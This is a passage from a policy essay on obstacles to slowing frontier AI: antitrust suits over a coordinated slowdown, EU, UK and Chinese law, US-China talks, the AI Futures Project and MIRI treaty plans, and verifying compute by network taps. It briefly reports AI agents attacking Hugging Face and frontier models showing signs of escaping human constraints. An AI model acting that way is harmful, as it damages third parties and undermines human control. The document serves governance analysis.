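Whether the government has to pay depends partly on what it promised. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data about its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that publishing data the company had submitted under a legal guarantee of secrecy could be a taking. It also held that publishing data submitted after Congress had warned companies that officials might disclose it was not a taking, because Monsanto had chosen to submit that data in return for permission to sell its products.

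This suggests Congress could require more openness about future research by giving notice first. But notice may not always be enough. In 2002 an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though tobacco companies knew about the law in advance.

SB 53 mostly avoids the problem by letting companies redact trade secrets. The AI Futures Project's "total research transparency" would raise it directly. If Congress made Larkspur publish every algorithm it had already developed in secret, Larkspur could demand compensation for its lost advantage, and the total compensation across the industry could be enormous.

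Confidential reports are much safer. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority, and public records law exempts trade secrets from disclosure. Private auditors are not federal officials, so a statute that sent them into AI companies should give them a similar duty of secrecy and a similar penalty for breaking it. Whistleblowers already have some protection. Since 2016, they have been immune from liability under trade-secret law for confidentially reporting a suspected violation of law to the government.

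### Why a voluntary slowdown is legally risky

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two AI companies agreed to delay their next models, their customers would wait longer for a better product, and a court could treat the deal as an ordinary agreement to limit output.

Safety is not an easy defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an agreement among engineers not to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and an industry could not overrule that choice.

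On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this made the subscriptions less valuable.

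The subscribers' main evidence is public. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. The complaint also cites the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The subscribers object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own.

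The case is weak on evidence of an agreement. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. The four leaders named no date, speed or limit that they would all follow. OpenAI released a new frontier model in November, and Anthropic announced its six-week delay alone. But an agreement can be illegal without a signed contract. Amodei has said that Anthropic would adopt a longer waiting period if its competitors did the same, and a plaintiff could call that an offer.

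The potential cost is large enough to make lawyers cautious. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal six-month slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions by 5%. Their loss would be $60 million. Antitrust law triples damages, so the companies would owe $180 million, and plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of them.

In the September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least to enable them with a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver, according to the Associated Press. Both have a point. A company can improve its own safeguards without permission, and sharing a method for detecting deceptive models carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on a release date. But an agreement on the pace of development would need legal protection.

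A broad exemption would also be risky, because companies could use safety talks to fix prices or keep out newcomers. Regulators could instead publish guidance on which talks they consider acceptable, but this would cover only what the regulators themselves intend to do, and private subscribers could still sue.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets companies make voluntary agreements that the government approves as helpful to national defence, and gives them a defence if they are sued under antitrust law for carrying those agreements out. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that such an agreement could cover shared safety standards, a pause, or an agreed pace for increasing the size of training runs. FEMA used section 708 in 2020 so that companies could coordinate the supply of medical equipment.

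Unlike most of the act, section 708 does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. It would require more from the government than Amodei's waiver, because officials must sponsor the agreement, attend the meetings and check that a less anticompetitive plan would not work. That supervision would make it harder for companies to misuse the talks. Subscribers could still argue that slowing AI down does not help national defence, but the government would not be forcing anyone to join. Section 708 therefore looks like the best existing legal basis for a slowdown, if the companies want one.

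If they do not, Congress would have to impose the limit itself. Antitrust law would then be a minor problem, since a company that waits 90 days because a statute requires it has not made an agreement with its rivals. Even the subscribers do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

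## What stands in the way in other countries and between them?

A limit passed by Congress would not bind developers abroad, and no other government has one ready. The European Union and China already regulate finished models, and Britain mostly regulates particular uses of them. None of the three limits how much computing power a company may use for research or requires it to wait before using a new model. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier development, but so far the two governments have agreed only to talk, to warn each other of incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

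### What European law could stop

The AI Act gives the European Commission more power over frontier models than any American regulator has, including the power to take a model off the European market. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A company has to notify the Commission of a large training run but does not need permission.

The Act's preamble also exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether automated AI research qualifies, since it produces the company's next product. If the Commission decided that such research was not exempt, the Act would cover some of the internal use that worries people most.

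The Commission could also influence development by threatening to close the European market. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, earned a quarter of its $700 million revenue in the EU. Losing those sales would cost it $175 million a year, more than eight times the maximum fine of about $21 million. Larkspur might change how it trained its next model to avoid that loss. But it could also leave Europe and keep using the model for research in San Francisco.

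Most of the pressure on the EU is to loosen its AI Act. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend key parts of the Act for two years. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice the same month. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk uses, though not its duties for frontier models. A cap on training would be much more controversial than those duties and would affect few companies, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China.

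### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, wants Britain to lead on AI safety. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he plans to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a "new global code" for AI. He has been less keen on a British law. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the Labour Party conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, so there was no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

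Narayan said that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

Neither amounts to a ban. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but it has probably not committed a crime. Training abroad avoids even that risk. Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had illegally trained on its pictures, for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court then rejected a claim about the model itself, because the model did not store the pictures.

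Britain is short of data centres, but the government is trying to end the shortage. It estimated British capacity at 1.6 gigawatts in late 2024 and expects 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts by 2030. Narayan also wants more capacity, so that Britain can build some AI of its own.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes and software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. The committee also wants to make it harder for developers to pass liability to the organisations that use their models. These measures would address harm that people already suffer, but they would not limit how fast a company could automate its research.

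Ritchie comes closer to proposing tramlines in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and Ritchie, a Labour supporter, wants Burnham to keep that promise. Ritchie wants a regulator to enforce the commitments that most frontier companies made voluntarily at the Seoul summit in 2024, including testing models before release. Ritchie would also consider blocking some models from being built.

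Britain's AI Security Institute cannot do this job because it has no power to make companies cooperate or fix problems. Giving it that power might make companies less candid with it. Ritchie therefore proposes a separate regulator, with strict limits on the information the two bodies could share.

Britain has little influence over companies that train their models elsewhere. When the US government cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 in June, British officials had no say. Ritchie concedes that banning a foreign model would not protect Britain from a pandemic someone caused with it, but argues that its own rules would give Britain more to bargain with. That seems right, though the effect would probably be small. Britain's best source of influence may be Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work abroad.

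### China's plans and its statements on loss of control

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Chinese officials announced in November that they would draft legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. Such a law could cover training, which current rules mostly don't regulate. Since 2023 many companies have had to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, but the rules exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. The officials have promised safety standards, which may or may not restrict the pace of development.

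The government has also begun to discuss loss of control more openly. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September, explicitly adds it to the list of risks. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Other officials still dismiss such fears as American scaremongering. Thorbecke thinks the party has a selfish reason to take the danger seriously, since uncontrolled AI could threaten its hold on power.

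Chinese companies disclosed very little until recently. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Several large companies have since done more. Tencent published an 81-page system card that included outside evaluations, and DeepSeek had outside assessors examine the risk of people losing control of its V4 Pro system. Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed.

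These steps make it harder to argue that Chinese developers ignore safety, but they are weak evidence that China would accept limits, because a company can publish a system card without slowing development.

### Would American limits hand China the lead?

Opponents of American limits argue that if only American companies slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them. The most capable AI would then belong to companies under an authoritarian government, and the world would face the same dangers slightly later. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

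The size of that lead depends on how one measures it. In August the AI Futures Project put it at four to eight months. In October Epoch AI estimated that models with downloadable weights, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In December the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. Companies in both countries keep some of their best models private, so the real gap could be wider or narrower.

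China is much further behind in chips. Bessent said it was "probably many years behind", though he was defending the administration's export controls at the time. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. The best Nvidia chip China is allowed to buy is the H200, and in November the Commerce Department also restricted China's use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

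The main reply to the objection is that much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that American companies discovered, so they would have less to copy or steal if American companies slowed down. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks China would need about a year to close a gap of four to eight months, even if American development stopped.

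How quickly China would catch up if American companies slowed down depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying them. Suppose China is consistently six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if American progress stopped. Its own research then runs at half the American speed, and copying accounts for the other half of its present pace. If American companies slowed to half speed, China would have half as much to copy and would move at three-quarters of its present speed. It would gain a quarter of a month each month and need two years to catch up. If its present speed came entirely from its own research, it would catch up in one year.

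The calculation assumes that copying stops as soon as American progress slows, but Chinese companies could go on learning from existing American models for some time. A rule that makes companies serve more customers might help the Chinese companies by making those models cheaper to use. But China's shortage of chips would hold it back more if it had to do more of its own research.

Racing may not preserve the lead either. American companies cannot yet reliably keep out another government's spies, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company trained it. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it matters most. It adds that the government could lift the limits if China came close to overtaking. To do so, officials would need to know how close China was, which will be harder to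 judge if more Chinese companies follow Alibaba in keeping their best models closed.

The objection is therefore strong against a long American halt but fairly weak against a moderate cap or waiting period of about a year, combined with better security. Even Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would halt dangerous AI development worldwide, think the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

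### The talks of autumn 2026

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. A broad agreement to slow AI looked unlikely from the start. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, saw room only for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

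Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week produced a modest result. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents seventh. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. California's incident rule has shown how much such definitions matter. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, American officials could have argued that they had nothing to report.

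Bessent set out somewhat larger aims on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the dialogue to include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release. Common tests would help with a later agreement, because the two countries could hardly set a capability limit if they measured capability differently.

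Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

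The military pledge may be one of the hardest to verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to check some AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. Armies do not want a rival's inspectors examining their drones. Data centres are easier to inspect because many are civilian and all stay in one place.

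Nothing the US and Chinese governments have announced would limit the pace of AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty

The two most detailed proposals for an agreement differ mainly in whether frontier development would continue. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies keep building more capable models, but slowly and with their research open to the public. *AI 2040* describes dozens of companies around the world catching up with the frontier.

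The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with a year at most for American limits alone. But a longer agreement would be more dangerous if it collapsed, because both countries would have built up huge numbers of chips they weren't using to improve capabilities, and each could switch them to research at once. Plan A is meant to prevent a collapse through "mutually assured compute destruction", an idea borrowed from nuclear deterrence. A country that expected to lose its data centres if the deal broke down would have little reason to break it. But the threat could also lead a country to attack after a false alarm.

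Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose stopping frontier development altogether. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's disclosure law. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Larkspur's model, at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, would be at 300 times the treaty's limit. Even the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the limit.

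Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous. But a low ceiling is harder to enforce. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 116 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. They argue that inspectors can verify the limits because frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips. This gives good reason to expect inspectors to find a large secret project, but they could miss one only slightly above the ceiling. A violation that small might not be dangerous at first.

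Better algorithms would let developers build more dangerous systems with the same number of operations, so the draft treaty also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. This is much more intrusive than a limit on chips, because it restricts what scientists may study.

An executive council, initially the United States and China, would run the agreement. Member countries would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how people use them. *Article VII*, from a version of the treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. It would let a country keep using its chips if inspectors could confirm that the use was safe, much as countries without nuclear weapons may run reactors under inspection.

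Other countries would have to join too. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal between only the United States and China would fail within a couple of years, when the next-closest country caught up. Under their proposed treaty, member countries would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and would disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence if necessary. They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, might expose secrets, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist, and outline a version that countries could adopt in stages.

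### Which checks exist today?

Inspectors under either plan would have to confirm what known data centres were doing and make sure that a country had no secret ones. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), most proposals start with chips because large clusters, which take up space and use a lot of power, are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

| What inspectors need to know | Method | Status |
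|---|---|---|
| How many chips a known data centre has, and whether any leave | Visits, counting and security cameras | Could start at once, if governments let inspectors in |
| Where chips are, without visiting | Signals from the chips themselves | Depends on protecting a secret key in each chip |
| What the chips are doing | Recording data traffic and re-running samples of the work | Designs exist, but still need pilots |
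| Whether a country has secret data centres | Sales records, power use and intelligence | Partly possible now; may miss well-hidden sites |
| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible now, but far from certain to work |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspections of the first kind need no new technology. They could support a limit on how many chips a country may have, or confirm that a data centre had shut down, but they could not show whether a working data centre was serving customers or training a banned model.

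The leading idea for finding that out is the network tap, a device on the cables that carry data into and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes taps that compute a "hash" of everything that passes, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The operator keeps the data and gives inspectors only the hashes. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, where machines check whether the work complied with the agreement. A separate device would remove signals hidden in the traffic, which hashes alone cannot reveal.

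Random checks can be effective at detecting forbidden training because a training run involves many pieces of work. If 500 of a data centre's records come from forbidden training and inspectors check a random 1% of all records, the chance that they miss all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes checking records on computers with no outside network connection, which helps protect trade secrets.

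Coarser checks would be cheaper, but they might not be enough between rival countries. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing a model's total training operations, or how a country divides its chips between training and serving customers, would not stop covert development. American auditors could rely on such totals to enforce a domestic cap because they could also question staff, and courts could punish lies. But a foreign government could order its engineers to lie and then protect them.

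Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a basic version that would not require either country to trust the other's chips. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says engineers still have to find out whether they can tap the fastest optical cables without weakening the signal too much, and whether factories could make enough of the equipment in time. Cankaya suggests starting with a demonstration in which a data centre can run existing models but not train new ones.

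The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments made a deal before such tools were ready, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. It also wants governments to start tracking chips now, before many more disappear, because better taps would not help with chips that inspectors had never found.

Nuclear arms control is an encouraging but slow precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it only came into force in 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test on its own territory. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a model for AI. American and Chinese engineers could similarly install taps in one data centre in each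 country without their governments first agreeing on any limits.
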